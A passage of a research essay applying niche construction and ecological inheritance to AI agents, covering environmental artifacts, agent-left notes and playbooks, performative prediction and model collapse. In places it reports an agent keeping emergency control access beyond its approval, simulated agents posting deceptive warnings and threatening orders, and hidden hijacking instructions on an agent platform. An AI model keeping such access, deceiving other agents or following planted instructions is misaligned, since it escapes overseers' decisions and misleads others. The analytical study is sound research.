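Costs alone can produce behavior that looks like a long-term plan. Suppose a round of readings by technician costs 10, while sensors cost 30 to install and 2 per round to read, so the first round by sensor costs 32. A planner that minimizes this week's cost will choose technicians every week, even though sensors would be cheaper overall if the utility needed at least four rounds (38 against 40 for four).

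Then a leak appears, and the manager asks for five rounds in one week, which makes sensors the cheaper option. Once the sensors are installed, they remain cheaper even in ordinary weeks.

| Situation | Technicians | Sensors | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week, no sensors yet | 10 | 32 | Technicians |
| Leak week, five rounds, no sensors yet | 50 | 40 | Sensors |
| Ordinary week after the leak | 10 | 2 | Sensors |
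| Ordinary week, sensors need repairs costing 6 | 10 | 8 | Sensors |
| Ordinary week, sensors need repairs costing 12 | 10 | 14 | Technicians |

No component has a policy of automation, although an outside observer might reasonably infer one after seeing the utility adopt sensors, use them every week and usually repair them when they break. The planner pays for repairs that cost less than 8 only because that is the cheapest way to get this week's readings.

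How long the pattern lasts depends on wear. Suppose restoring the sensors to working order costs 1 for each week since they were last serviced. With weekly use, a round costs 3 and the sensors last indefinitely, because each use renews them. If the utility stops taking readings for more than eight weeks, technicians become cheaper again, and the planner never returns to sensors unless there is another leak.

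Two utilities with identical stations and planners could plan differently for years because only one once had a leak. Starting conditions had the same kind of lasting effect in the two-locus model.

The planner needs no memory for any of this because it can see the sensors. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) formalizes how an environment can serve as an agent's memory. It defines an "artifact" as an observation that carries information about the past, and proves that artifacts reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its experiments, agents trained by reward used their surroundings this way. In the water example, all the planner needs to know about past weeks is whether working sensors exist and what state they are in, which an inspection on Monday shows.

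Sensors are harmless, but the same cost comparison applies to riskier changes. Suppose a task agent receives broad access to the utility's control systems during an emergency, and nobody revokes it. Later plans that use this access will be quicker and cheaper than plans that wait for approval. Critics who compare plans by cost will tend to favor them, and each plan may stay within its budget. The manager approved the access only for the emergency, and nobody decided to make it permanent. Monitors could catch this only if they compare conditions across cycles.

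### Three explanations for continuity

When an AI system does the same thing week after week, at least three explanations are possible:

- People keep asking for it. The manager's request specifies sensors every Monday.
- Someone or something wrote the goal down in the environment. For example, a file that planners read tells them to use sensors.
- Only costs and options have changed, as in the example above.

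Each explanation predicts a different response when the environment is changed. The utility can test the written-goals explanation by deleting the text and keeping the sensors. This is informative only when the text and the costs favor different choices, so the utility should try it in a week when repairs make sensors more expensive than technicians. It can test the costs-and-options explanation by removing the sensors and keeping the text. A planner that only compares this week's costs will then go back to technicians, while one that follows an instruction to use sensors will pay to reinstall them. To test the repeated-requests explanation, the utility can give a different planner the same request without the text or the sensors and see whether it installs sensors.

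| What keeps the pattern going | Delete the text, in a week when sensors cost more | Remove the sensors, keep the text | Different planner, no text, no sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's requests | Uses sensors | Reinstalls sensors | Installs sensors |
| A written goal | Switches to technicians | Reinstalls sensors | Uses technicians |
| Costs and options only | Uses technicians, with or without the text | Uses technicians | Uses technicians |

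Using a different planner also helps test whether the model itself has a learned preference for sensors. If the old planner installs them at a loss when no request or text explains the choice, and a planner from another developer does not, the preference probably lies in the old planner's parameters.

The file and the low cost may each be enough to produce the behavior. If so, removing only one will leave the behavior unchanged, and a researcher who tried only that removal could wrongly conclude that the factor they removed did not matter. The safest design removes each one separately and then both together.

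Context files in a repository give coding agents standing instructions and background. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that files written by a language model changed agents' behavior and raised costs without significantly improving accuracy. The researchers suspected that the files mostly repeated existing documentation. When they deleted that documentation and kept the files, the files improved performance by 2.7% on average. Text can therefore appear useless because other text nearby contains the same information, so a test of whether written goals have an effect has to remove every copy.

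The test also has to measure more than success or failure. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no gain in correctness from context files in three Python repositories, but could rule out only gains larger than roughly 10 to 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the files did reduce wasted runs of the full test suite. An instruction can change which plan a system follows without changing whether the plan works. Experiments with notes that agents leave for one another raise further questions about written goals, because the notes can contain instructions that no person wrote.

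### When is a built environment evidence of a goal?

Biologists face a similar question when an organism benefits from something it has made. *Foxes in the Snow*, an essay on Richard Dawkins's website, retells an example from the biologist George Williams. A fox runs repeatedly along its own tracks in the snow. Its paws flatten the snow, so each journey is easier and faster than the last. The easier path is a by-product, unlike a beaver's dam. The fox's paws are not adapted for flattening snow, because any paws would do it.

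The sensors are closer to the fox's track, because the planner chose them to deal with the leak, and later readings were easy to get only as a by-product. Fromhage and Houston argue that directed adaptation takes far more than organisms and environments affecting each other, and that the changes must tend toward whatever raises fitness. Likewise, an AI planner can shape its environment and respond to it for years without the system having any goal that spans cycles.

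Better evidence of such a goal would be a system that repeatedly pays for an effect its current task does not need, such as a planner that installs sensors in an ordinary week, paying 32 for a job that would otherwise cost 10. A single purchase could be a mistake, for instance if the planner had estimated the installation at 5, so its cost estimates need checking. Varying how many future rounds the planner expects would also help. A planner that saves money over time should install sensors if it expects four rounds and use technicians if it expects three. If it installs sensors even for a single round, saving money does not explain the choice. Even stronger evidence would be a system that found another way to automate the readings when no sensors were available, or that paid more than 8 to repair them.

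Even this would not show that the goal belongs to the AI system. The manager might have asked for the lowest cost over the year, which would make installing sensors early the right response. The three tests for continuity are therefore worth running first. If neither people's requests nor written text explains the behavior, the planner's training is worth examining next, since training can reward a model for effects that appear only in later cycles.

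A built-up environment is weak evidence of a goal on its own, but it can still do harm. The manager who never revoked the emergency access faces much the same risk whether or not any component has a goal of keeping it.

### Resetting the environment between cycles

The most direct remedy is to restore the starting state after each cycle. If the utility took down its sensors every Friday, the planner would choose technicians at 10 over sensors at 32 each Monday. This closes the route completely, but it costs 8 a week, or 416 a year, plus the cost of taking the sensors down. A reset makes most sense for changes with small benefits and large risks, such as the emergency access.

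Restoring an old copy of a repository takes almost no effort, but it discards the work done since. In Pan and colleagues' benchmark, 145 of the 200 later tasks extended, modified or depended on behavior that earlier tasks had introduced, so a complete reset would remove what most of them needed.

A compromise is to return only to states that have passed a check. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems whose parts adapt to one another, lists rollback to verified states as a safeguard but does not develop it into a procedure. Rollback would remove faulty code that a later agent might copy, but the failing tests would still fail because the older code also lacks the requested feature, which someone would still have to implement properly. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents make sure all earlier tests still pass before treating a change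 as complete. This requires extra test runs and catches only the faults that the available tests cover.

Asking agents to work more cleanly has had limited success. Orlanski and colleagues tried prompts that warned against bloated code or required a written plan. The prompts made the initial code much better, but it still got worse at about the same rate as it grew, and cost per stage rose by about 12%. This suggests treating cleanup as a separate task. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing obsolete code without changing what a program does, compares an explicit cleanup instruction with a general request for repairs to test whether models clean up without being told to.

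Wang and colleagues propose marking each temporary workaround with a weight that decays over time, following

Mₜ = M₀e^(−λΔt)

where M₀ is the starting weight, Δt is the time since the agent added the workaround, and λ sets the rate of decay according to how variable the program's data are. When the weight nears zero, the next agent can remove the workaround. The proposal is sensible for faults that disappear for good, but risky for faults that are merely rare. Suppose the weight halves every 30 days and agents remove anything below a tenth of its starting weight. A workaround for an end-of-year accounting fault would go after about 100 days, in April, and the fault would return in December.

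Giving the planner a record of the original conditions may be cheaper than reversing earlier changes, since planning usually costs less than building. The agency could occasionally plan the same job twice, once from current conditions and once from that record, and carry out only the plan that people choose. A difference between the two plans shows which earlier changes now affect decisions, and the manager can then decide whether to keep the sensors or withdraw the access. The comparison depends on an accurate record, which the agency has to save before the first cycle.

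### A developmental niche, with nothing selected

When a system's parameters are fixed, the changed environment influences what the system does without any selection among systems. The environment therefore resembles what Stotz calls the developmental niche. Planners with the same parameters propose technicians in one world and sensors in another, just as water fleas with the same genes may or may not grow helmets, depending on their environment.

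Critics and managers select among plans, and sensors change which plan wins, but a winning plan leaves no descendants. Next Monday's proposals come from the same parameters and the current conditions, whichever plan won this week. If the utility saved winning plans as templates and its planners copied the successful ones more often, plans would be heritable variants, and the sensors could alter selection among them.

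The fixed-model route can meet only one of Matthews and colleagues' three tests, the test of modification. The sensors are a large and lasting change, as is much of the code that agents leave behind. The route fails the tests of changed selection and evolutionary response because there is no population of heritable variants for the environment to select among. Strictly speaking, this is not niche construction as the theory's founders define it, although the change persists through the environment in a way that resembles ecological inheritance.

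Zong and colleagues' definitions lead to a similar result. They treat an agent as a model plus its "harness", the memory, tools and prompts around it, and they count a system as co-evolving only if at least two parts change and put pressure on each other. A fixed agent in a changing world does not qualify. But editing the planners' instruction file changes the agent if the file counts as memory, which belongs to the harness, and not if it counts as part of the environment. Anyone who claims that an AI system has or has not evolved should therefore state where they draw the line between agent and environment.

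Cues can mislead planners, just as they can mislead water fleas into growing defensive helmets where there are no predators. An instruction to use sensors can remain in a file after the sensors have failed. Planners that trust the instruction will choose badly until someone corrects it, while planners that check the sensors themselves avoid this problem.

The parallel is weaker for how long the response lasts. A flea's development shapes its body, whereas a fixed model with no memory starts each cycle afresh, so all the delay lies in the environment. If someone restores the original conditions in full, including any notes, the system's original behavior should return in the next cycle, apart from random variation. If it does not, something other than the environment has changed, such as people's requests, the harness or the model.

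## AI agents that inherit what earlier agents left behind

The planners and coding agents discussed so far mostly encountered their own earlier work. Agents can also encounter artifacts that other agents made, including agents that no longer exist. An artifact here is a file, note, program or other lasting object that an agent leaves in its environment. Most of the artifacts researchers have studied are text, so a later agent can read, follow, rewrite or ignore them.

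### A simulated world with short lives and lasting notes

The most direct experiment is *TerraLingua* (Paolo and colleagues, 2026), which cites niche construction theory as a parallel. It places 20 agents on a grid of 50 by 50 cells, and a language model chooses each agent's actions. An agent starts with 50 units of energy, loses one at every step and gains more by moving onto food. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. An agent with enough energy can produce an offspring, which inherits its parent's personality with random changes. The model reads this personality, a list of numbers for traits such as agreeableness and dominance, at every step.

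Each agent takes one action per step. It can move, reproduce, give energy to a neighbor, take energy from one, or create an artifact, which is a piece of text in a grid cell. The maker can set the artifact to last for a limited time or forever. Later visitors to the cell can read it, edit it, carry it away or destroy it. Agents can also send messages to others nearby, but their memory is only a short text that is lost when they die. What an agent has learned can therefore outlive it only through messages or artifacts.

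In the core condition, food was scarce and artifacts worked as described. In the "inert" condition, agents could still make artifacts but could never perceive them afterward. Each condition had five runs, each lasting 3,000 steps unless the population died out first.

| Condition | Change from the core condition | Average length of run (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 | 5.31 |
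| Inert | Agents cannot perceive artifacts | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| No motivation | Prompt contains only the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Creative | Prompt encourages creation and innovation | 108 | 9.62 |
| Long memory | Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Abundance | Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.70 |

Agents that could perceive artifacts each made 61% more of them than agents that could not. Populations without this ability lasted 35% longer, so they still made a very large number of artifacts in total.

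Since no agent lives past 100 steps, a population that lasts 1,671 steps spans at least 17 generations. Artifacts often connected these generations. In one core run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to rules for sharing energy and finally to a detailed master plan. In another case, an agent left path markers to find its own way, and other agents later used them to navigate and find food.

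Some artifacts contained instructions written by agents, not people. At step 2,603, late in one run, an agent posted an order for everyone to report to a particular cell. In other artifacts, agents rejected such orders and called for independence, and at step 2,790 an agent posted a new order threatening anyone who collaborated without permission. The dispute lasted 187 steps, so no agent lived through all of it. This shows that a written demand can outlast its author, but not how many agents obeyed.

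### Why visible artifacts raised output but not survival

A visible artifact gives the next agent something to answer, copy or extend, which probably explains much of the higher output. Output also depended on the prompt, which in the core and inert conditions told agents that artifacts had effects for them to discover. Without that encouragement, agents that could perceive artifacts made 2.33 each, fewer than the 3.29 that encouraged agents made when artifacts were invisible.

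Cooperation has a similar explanation. Agents that can read the same plan can divide up the grid or agree on when to share food without being in the same place. In the inert condition, agents had only messages and their own memory, and they took energy from one another far more often than in any other condition. But agents could also use artifacts at one another's expense. One agent posted a false warning about scarce food in the south, and its recorded reasoning showed that it wanted to keep others away.

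Artifacts in this world are only text, so they cannot grow food, store it or provide shelter. Agents physically change their surroundings only by eating the food. A good map helps the agents that read it, but they still compete for the same supply. Making or editing an artifact also takes a step that the agent could have spent looking for food, and the agent loses a unit of energy either way. In the creative condition, the extreme case, agents made many artifacts, neglected food and reproduction, and died out after an average of 108 steps.

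Paolo and colleagues suggest that the inert populations may also have survived so long because their agents had less text to process. The two conditions with longer memory fit this explanation, because agents with more text in their prompts died out sooner, even where food was plentiful. A direct test would add irrelevant text to the inert agents' prompts, matching the length of the missing artifacts. If the populations then died out as early as those in the core condition, the amount of text would be a good explanation.

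The survival gap might also be due to chance. The inert populations lasted 579 steps longer on average, but each average covers only five runs. If one population died out at step 100 instead of reaching step 3,000, its group's average would fall by 580 steps. The experiment seems to give no sign that visible artifacts helped populations survive, and only weak evidence that they did harm.

The inert condition hides artifacts made by dead agents, by living neighbors, and by the agent itself, so the loss of any of these could account for the difference in output or cooperation. Hiding only the artifacts whose makers had died would isolate the effect of inheritance.

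### Relying on a language model to score behavior

The long runs produced far more text than the researchers could read, so they had "AI Anthropologist" models from the Claude family read the logs. The agents themselves ran on a DeepSeek model. The Claude models tagged events such as conflict and altruism, checked their own tags against the logs, scored the novelty of artifacts and judged which artifacts had influenced which.

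When the models scored agents individually, aggression was highest in the inert condition, at 0.12 tags per agent, while altruism fell to 0.31. The aggression result does not depend entirely on the scoring model, because logged counts of energy-taking were also highest in that condition. But when the models scored whole communities, aggression was highest in the abundance condition, where artifacts were visible. Individual agents may have stolen from one another more when artifacts were not visible, but it is not clear that their societies were the most hostile.

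Some other differences follow partly from the definitions. The researchers define tool use as sustained use of artifacts, which agents cannot do if they cannot perceive artifacts. They also identified communities by adding up the contacts between agents, counting an exchange of artifacts ten times as much as a message. Removing those exchanges weakens the measured ties between agents even if they send just as many messages. The finding that inert populations split into many loose communities, 16.6 on average, is therefore less informative than it looks.

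The ancestry of artifacts provides a check on the scoring. The longest chain in which one artifact influenced the next averaged 175 links per run in the core condition and 51 in the inert condition, where agents could not perceive any artifact. Some of those 51 links may be real, since agents could remember what they had written or hear about artifacts in messages. In other cases, the scoring model may have mistaken two similar notes for parent and child. The difference still suggests that agents built more on earlier work when they could see artifacts, especially since the inert runs had more time to form long chains. But some of the 175 links may not involve an inherited artifact.

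The researchers averaged five scores for each artifact's novelty, which reduces random variation but not a consistent bias such as a preference for formal-sounding documents. The simulation directly counted how long populations lasted, how many artifacts agents made and how often they took energy, so those results are more reliable.

### Playbooks and instruction files

An inherited record may help more when its readers face the same task as its author. In *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026), agents practiced in several simulated worlds over a series of rounds. After each round, every agent wrote a playbook of what it had tried, what it had observed and what it still doubted. The next round's agents started in fresh conversations with the task instructions and the earlier playbooks. The world also started over, so only the playbooks passed from one round to the next.

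In Chi and colleagues' hide-and-seek game, agents started with empty playbooks. By round 4, hiders were moving panels to build shelters, and by round 10, seekers were using ramps to cross walls. In a 2019 study, agents that learned by trial and error from scratch needed about 25 million and 100 million training episodes, respectively, to reach the same milestones. Chi and colleagues caution against using these figures to calculate relative efficiency, because their agents ran on a model that already encoded what ramps and shelters are for.

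They also ran four other worlds for four rounds each:

| World | Measure | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a dog engaged | Score | 13 | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| Two cars swapping ends of a one-lane bridge | Seconds (lower is better) | 71 | 68 | 45 | 41 |
| Two dogs herding sheep | Score out of 100 | 60 | 90.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
| Moving rocks with a wheel loader | Score out of 100 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 90.9 |

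Results in all four worlds were better at the end than at the start. But each number comes from one attempt, and attempts can differ widely. The loader's agent scored 30 with nothing to inherit, 0 with one round of playbooks and 90.9 with three. The reported results also include no fourth-round agents that started without playbooks, so luck could explain part of the improvement. A simple control would be to run each world many times with and without the inherited playbooks.

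The instructions for the dog task include this warning: "An inherited playbook is another attempt's claims, not ground truth." An agent that misjudged why its plan failed can pass on the wrong lesson, and the next agent may spend its limited time following it.

Coding agents already use standing instruction files, and the evidence there is less encouraging. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, files written by the projects' own developers did only slightly better than model-written ones, which seemed mostly to repeat existing documentation. A playbook about failed attempts is more likely to contain something new. So the value of an inherited text probably depends less on whether a person or an agent wrote it than on whether the reader could easily have learned the same thing without it.

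How much an inherited artifact helps also depends on what the reader can do with it. In *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Khushiyant (2025) simulated agents much simpler than language models, which follow fixed rules and leave markers for food and danger. On a combined measure of exploration, food and coordination, agents with their own memory but no markers scored 1,564, agents with neither scored 927, and agents with markers but no memory scored 910, so markers alone gave no measurable help. Markers did better than memory in very crowded worlds, though agents found food less efficiently there. Language models can read a note without special preparation, which is one reason artifacts matter more for agents that run on them.

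### Moltbook, persistent agents and Grok

Outside simulations, agents leave text on platforms that nobody resets. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026), which draws on niche construction to describe groups of language-model agents, reviews several such cases. One is Moltbook, a social platform mainly for AI agents, where they post, comment, vote and join communities. Old posts stay up, so later activity takes place among what earlier agents wrote. An archive of the site, covering several months and millions of interactions, includes spam, attempts to hijack other agents through hidden instructions, and replies in which agents correct one another.

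The archive shows that agents modify a shared environment on a large scale. It is weaker evidence of inheritance, because there is no version of Moltbook without the old posts to compare it with. Two agents may use the same phrase because one copied it from the other, because their models learned it in training, or because the people who set them up gave them similar instructions.

*Agents of Chaos*, a smaller study that Najarro and colleagues review, comes closer to showing how inheritance works. Six agents ran on separate virtual machines with persistent storage and could reach one another through chat and email. Each kept its identity, memory and routines in text files, which the software repeatedly fed back to the model and the agent could edit as it worked. The agents passed both useful procedures and unsafe instructions to one another. Because the files are readable, a researcher could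 replay an episode with one line deleted and see whether the behavior changes. Najarro and colleagues recommend this kind of experiment, which is impossible on a public site such as Moltbook.

In July 2025, an earlier version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler", which spread widely as a meme. xAI released Grok 4 within days. According to the company, when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web and found the meme about its predecessor. xAI said it then changed the model's prompts.

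Here a later model encountered the effects of an earlier model's behavior while answering users, so those effects did not need to enter its training data. The earlier model's posts were not a message to its successor, and the meme they left as a by-product reached Grok 4 largely because people had repeated it. This account relies on xAI's explanation of its own product, though the explanation is plausible for a chatbot that can search the web. xAI's response also shows a difference from the earthworm case, because a developer that sees such a loop can break it by editing a prompt.

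### Are readable notes ecological inheritance?

One could object that the comparison with ecological inheritance is a mistake because notes, playbooks and posts are a kind of culture. On this view, agents that read them are more like children learning from books than beavers inheriting a pond.

Odling-Smee and Laland (2012), in *Ecological Inheritance and Cultural Inheritance*, distinguish two channels of inheritance. The internal channel is reproduction, in which something passes directly from the parent's body to the offspring's. The external channel runs through the environment and can connect many ancestors to many descendants, whether or not they are related. Each channel can carry know-how, which they call "algorithmic information", or energy and matter.

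All four combinations have rough counterparts in agent systems:

| | Internal channel (reproduction) | External channel (environment) |
|---|---|---|
| Know-how | Genes; the personality that a simulated parent passes on | Language and traditions; notes, playbooks and memory files |
| Energy and matter | Yolk in an egg; the energy that a simulated parent gives its offspring | Ponds and soil; a utility's installed sensors |

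On this scheme, notes, like ponds, are inherited through the external channel. Odling-Smee and Laland conclude that cultural inheritance is a component of ecological inheritance. They admit that their first models treated ecological inheritance purely as a physical resource, but say this restriction is unnecessary. If the objection is that a readable legacy can never be ecological inheritance, it therefore fails.

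The difference still has consequences, and the same paper notes that physical and informational legacies may behave differently over time. A pond directly affects every beaver in it, while a note affects only agents that read it and act on it. The note can be false, like the warning about food in the south, and a reader can discount it. Copying a note also takes almost no effort, whereas each new pond needs another dam. A misleading note can therefore spread much faster than a badly built dam, but it is also easier to correct or delete.

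A stronger reason to use the term cautiously is that Odling-Smee and Laland do not count a change to an ecosystem as niche construction if it has no evolutionary consequence for any population. A leftover resource therefore does not qualify by itself. A playbook that makes the next agent more skillful is ordinary cultural inheritance. It becomes ecological inheritance only if it changes which variants do better. If it changes only how each agent behaves, it belongs to the developmental niche.

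### Which of the three tests each case meets

Matthews and colleagues' tests can give different answers depending on whether the recipients are the agents or the texts.

| Case and possible recipient | Significant modification | Changed selection | Evolutionary response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TerraLingua*, agents' personalities | Yes, but only in text | Possible, no direct evidence | No direct evidence |
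| *TerraLingua*, the artifacts themselves | Yes | Plausible | Plausible, but relies on a model's judgment of ancestry |
| *AgentGarten*, agents | Yes, through playbooks | No | No |
| Instruction files, coding agents | Yes | No | No |
| Moltbook, agents | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Grok 4 | Yes, in its search results | No evidence | No evidence |

In *AgentGarten*, each round starts with the same kind of agent and receives every earlier playbook, so neither agents nor playbooks undergo selection. If there were so many agents that later ones could read only a few playbooks, some playbooks would spread at the expense of others.

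The simulated notes in *TerraLingua* already compete in this way. Agents edited and extended some artifacts many times and ignored others, and their choices depended partly on which artifacts were already there. Odling-Smee and Laland call this cultural selection, in which people's collective decisions shape what others learn. The analogy with niche construction is fairly good if the artifacts are the recipients, but it then describes how texts evolve and is little help in judging whether the agents themselves are evolving.

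The agents' personalities are better suited to testing the biological idea, because they vary, pass from parent to offspring, and may affect survival. Artifacts could favor some personalities over others. For example, an honest agent that shares its food map might do well where others also share, but badly where they take its energy and leave nothing in return. Paolo and colleagues hold that artifacts shape later selection pressures, but their comparisons of the core and inert conditions cover survival, behavior and the artifacts themselves. A direct test would compare how common each trait became in the two conditions after the same number of steps. Because traits can become common by chance alone in such small populations, this test would need far more than five runs per condition.

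## Models trained on data that earlier models changed

An agent can ignore an old note it finds, and deleting the note ends its influence. But if a developer trains a new model on old notes, posts and web pages, the text helps set the model's parameters and keeps affecting its behavior even if someone later deletes all the originals.

This route from one model to the next has two steps. A deployed model changes what people write or do, either by producing text that they publish or by influencing their decisions. Developers then train a successor on data that record the result. (AI systems also write some of the code that trains their successors, which is a separate route.)

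### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Researchers have analyzed this loop mathematically for models much simpler than language models. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction "performative" if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on its own loan records, the new model learns from defaults that the old one helped to cause.

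The framework uses four symbols:

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- z stands for one item of data, such as an applicant's details and whether the applicant repaid.
- ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ predicts z.
- D(θ) is the distribution map. It gives the distribution of the data (how often each possible z occurs) once people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ.

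Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution, whereas here each model brings about its own. Retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

where E means the average and argmin_θ means the value of θ that makes that average smallest. In other words, the developer deploys model t, collects the data that result, and chooses as model t + 1 the parameters with the lowest average loss on those data. A stable point is a model that retraining returns unchanged, because it is already the best model for the data it brings about.

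This loop meets the two conditions for feedback in Lewontin's equations, because the data depend on the model and the next model depends on the data.

### Retraining a forecast of attendance

Suppose a website forecasts how many people will come to a weekly market. Ten people come regardless of the forecast, plus one more for every two people forecast, so average attendance is 10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the forecast. The loss is half the squared error, ½(z − θ)², where z is the actual attendance, so the forecast with the lowest average loss is the average attendance in the data.

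If the first forecast is 0, ten people come, so retraining gives a forecast of 10. That forecast brings 15 people, the next brings 17.5 on average, and the forecasts approach 20, the stable point that solves θ = 10 + 0.5θ. A check against attendance would then find the forecast accurate on average, although half of the crowd came because of it.

Perdomo and colleagues give general conditions under which retraining settles down like this. (Their ε, β and γ are unrelated to those in the two-locus model.)

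- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the distributions they bring about differ by at most ε times that distance. The measure of difference between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the data to turn one distribution into the other.
- β measures smoothness. The slope of the loss changes by at most β when θ or z changes by one unit.
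- γ measures strong convexity. The loss curves upward by at least γ everywhere, so it has a single, well-defined minimum.

Retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. In the market example, the slope of the loss is θ − z, so β and γ are both 1. Raising the forecast by one raises attendance by half, so ε is 0.5. The distance to the stable point halves with each retraining, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5.

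Once the sensitivity reaches 1, the guarantee no longer applies:

| Average attendance | Sensitivity ε | Successive forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 0.5θ | 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 |
| 10 + θ | 1 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | Rises by 10 each time, with no stable point |
| 10 − θ | 1 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates around a stable point at 5 |
| 10 + 1.5θ | 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Rises faster and faster |

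The third row describes a town where people avoid a market they expect to be crowded. Each forecast is wrong because people believed the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can also fail to converge at any sensitivity above zero if the loss is not smooth or not strongly convex.

### Stable models can be bad ones

In the market example, the stable forecast is also the best one, but this isn't true in general. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. For illustration, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening for one group of people and 30% for another, and that a confident forecast pushes the outcome further in the direction it predicts. The stable model forecasts 75% for the first group, and the event happens 75% of the time. The model with the lowest loss forecasts 83%, and the event happens about 77% of the time. This model is overconfident,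 but its overconfidence makes outcomes more certain and so easier to predict.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable point can even be the worst possible choice. Suppose a shop's model sets advertising at a level θ, which costs ½θ² and earns zθ, where demand z averages 0.8θ. With advertising at 1, the shop earns 0.8 and pays 0.5, for a profit of 0.3. But the retrained model treats the observed demand of 0.8 as fixed, so it cuts advertising to 0.8, the most profitable level for that demand. Demand then falls to 0.64, the next model cuts advertising to 0.64, and retraining continues toward zero, where the shop makes no profit. The sensitivity is 0.8 and β and γ are both 1, so the theorem guarantees that retraining will converge to this point.

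Convergence therefore says little about whether anyone should want the result, and the same caution applies to niche construction.

### What the framework leaves out

The theorem does not directly cover language models, because their loss is not strongly convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses, but only under different assumptions about how data respond to the model. Nobody knows ε for the web. The theory is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting what will happen.

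Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data, so in their framework each model's effect on the data ends when its successor replaces it. But old pages stay on the web, and developers keep old datasets. In the market example, suppose the developer retrains on a pool of data that gives three-quarters of the weight to the old pool and one-quarter to the newest attendance figures. The forecasts now go 10, 11.25, 12.3 and so on. They still approach 20, but the gap shrinks by only an eighth with each retraining.

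Memory matters more if the forecasts stop. In the original example, attendance falls back to 10 at once, and so would a new forecast based only on new data. With the pool, a model trained five rounds after the last forecast would still predict about 12.4. Models that no longer exist have shaped its training data, so this version includes a form of ecological inheritance, with the data pool playing the role of the soil.

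### Model collapse

For language models, the best-known version of the loop is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose information about the original data. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought it to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They trained generative models in sequence, each on output from the one before. Successive models gradually lost information about the original data, both in language models and in two simpler kinds of generative model.

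Rare content is especially easy to lose, through a process that resembles genetic drift. A phrase that appears in one of every 1,000 documents has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 documents. If a model learns only from a sample without the phrase, and the next model learns only from that model's output, the phrase is unlikely to return.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur if developers add synthetic (model-generated) data to the real data instead of replacing the real data.

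A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each model estimates an average, such as adult height, from a batch of data. It then generates a batch of the same size for the next model, centered on its estimate. Chance moves the average of every batch slightly off center. Let the expected squared error of the first model, which learns from one real batch, be 1.

If each model learns only from its predecessor's batch, it inherits the predecessor's error and adds another of the same size. After t retrainings, the expected squared error is t + 1, which grows without limit. If the developer keeps every batch, the newest one makes up only 1/(t + 1) of the data, so its error counts for less each time. The expected squared error is then

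1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(t + 1)²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The table adds a version in which each model learns from its predecessor's batch and a new real batch.

| Training data | After 1 retraining | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's output only | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| All real and synthetic data so far | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Predecessor's output and a new real batch | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

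Keeping the old data prevents runaway error, but the last model is still worse than the first. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also points out that accumulation in general can include so much synthetic data that the final model does worse than one trained on real data alone. In the table, models improve only when they are supplied with new real data. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) likewise concludes that performance cannot improve without a continual supply of real data.

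### Where the collapse question stands

Some researchers are much more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026), a literature review, reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the accumulation result, because an error can stay small and bounded without ever reaching zero. Suppose that 0.1% of the data always comes from a source whose average is wrong by one standard deviation. The overall average will then be wrong by a thousandth of a standard deviation, however much data the developer collects. Sampling error shrinks to the same size at about a million examples, and further data of the same kind adds little.

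*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* identifies at least four phenomena that the literature calls "collapse": error that grows without limit, output that narrows to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of quirks from earlier models. Evidence against runaway error is not evidence against the others, because a model could keep a low average error while picking up phrases its predecessors overused.

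Research in 2025 and 2026 has therefore moved from whether collapse happens to how much real data prevents it. The web accumulates data more than it replaces it, because old pages stay up and people keep writing new ones. People also filter what they publish. *From Collapse to Improvement* argues that a worse model should contaminate the next training set less, because people and algorithms discard its poor output. This filtering would limit obvious errors but do little about mistakes that read well.

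### How much of the web AI has written

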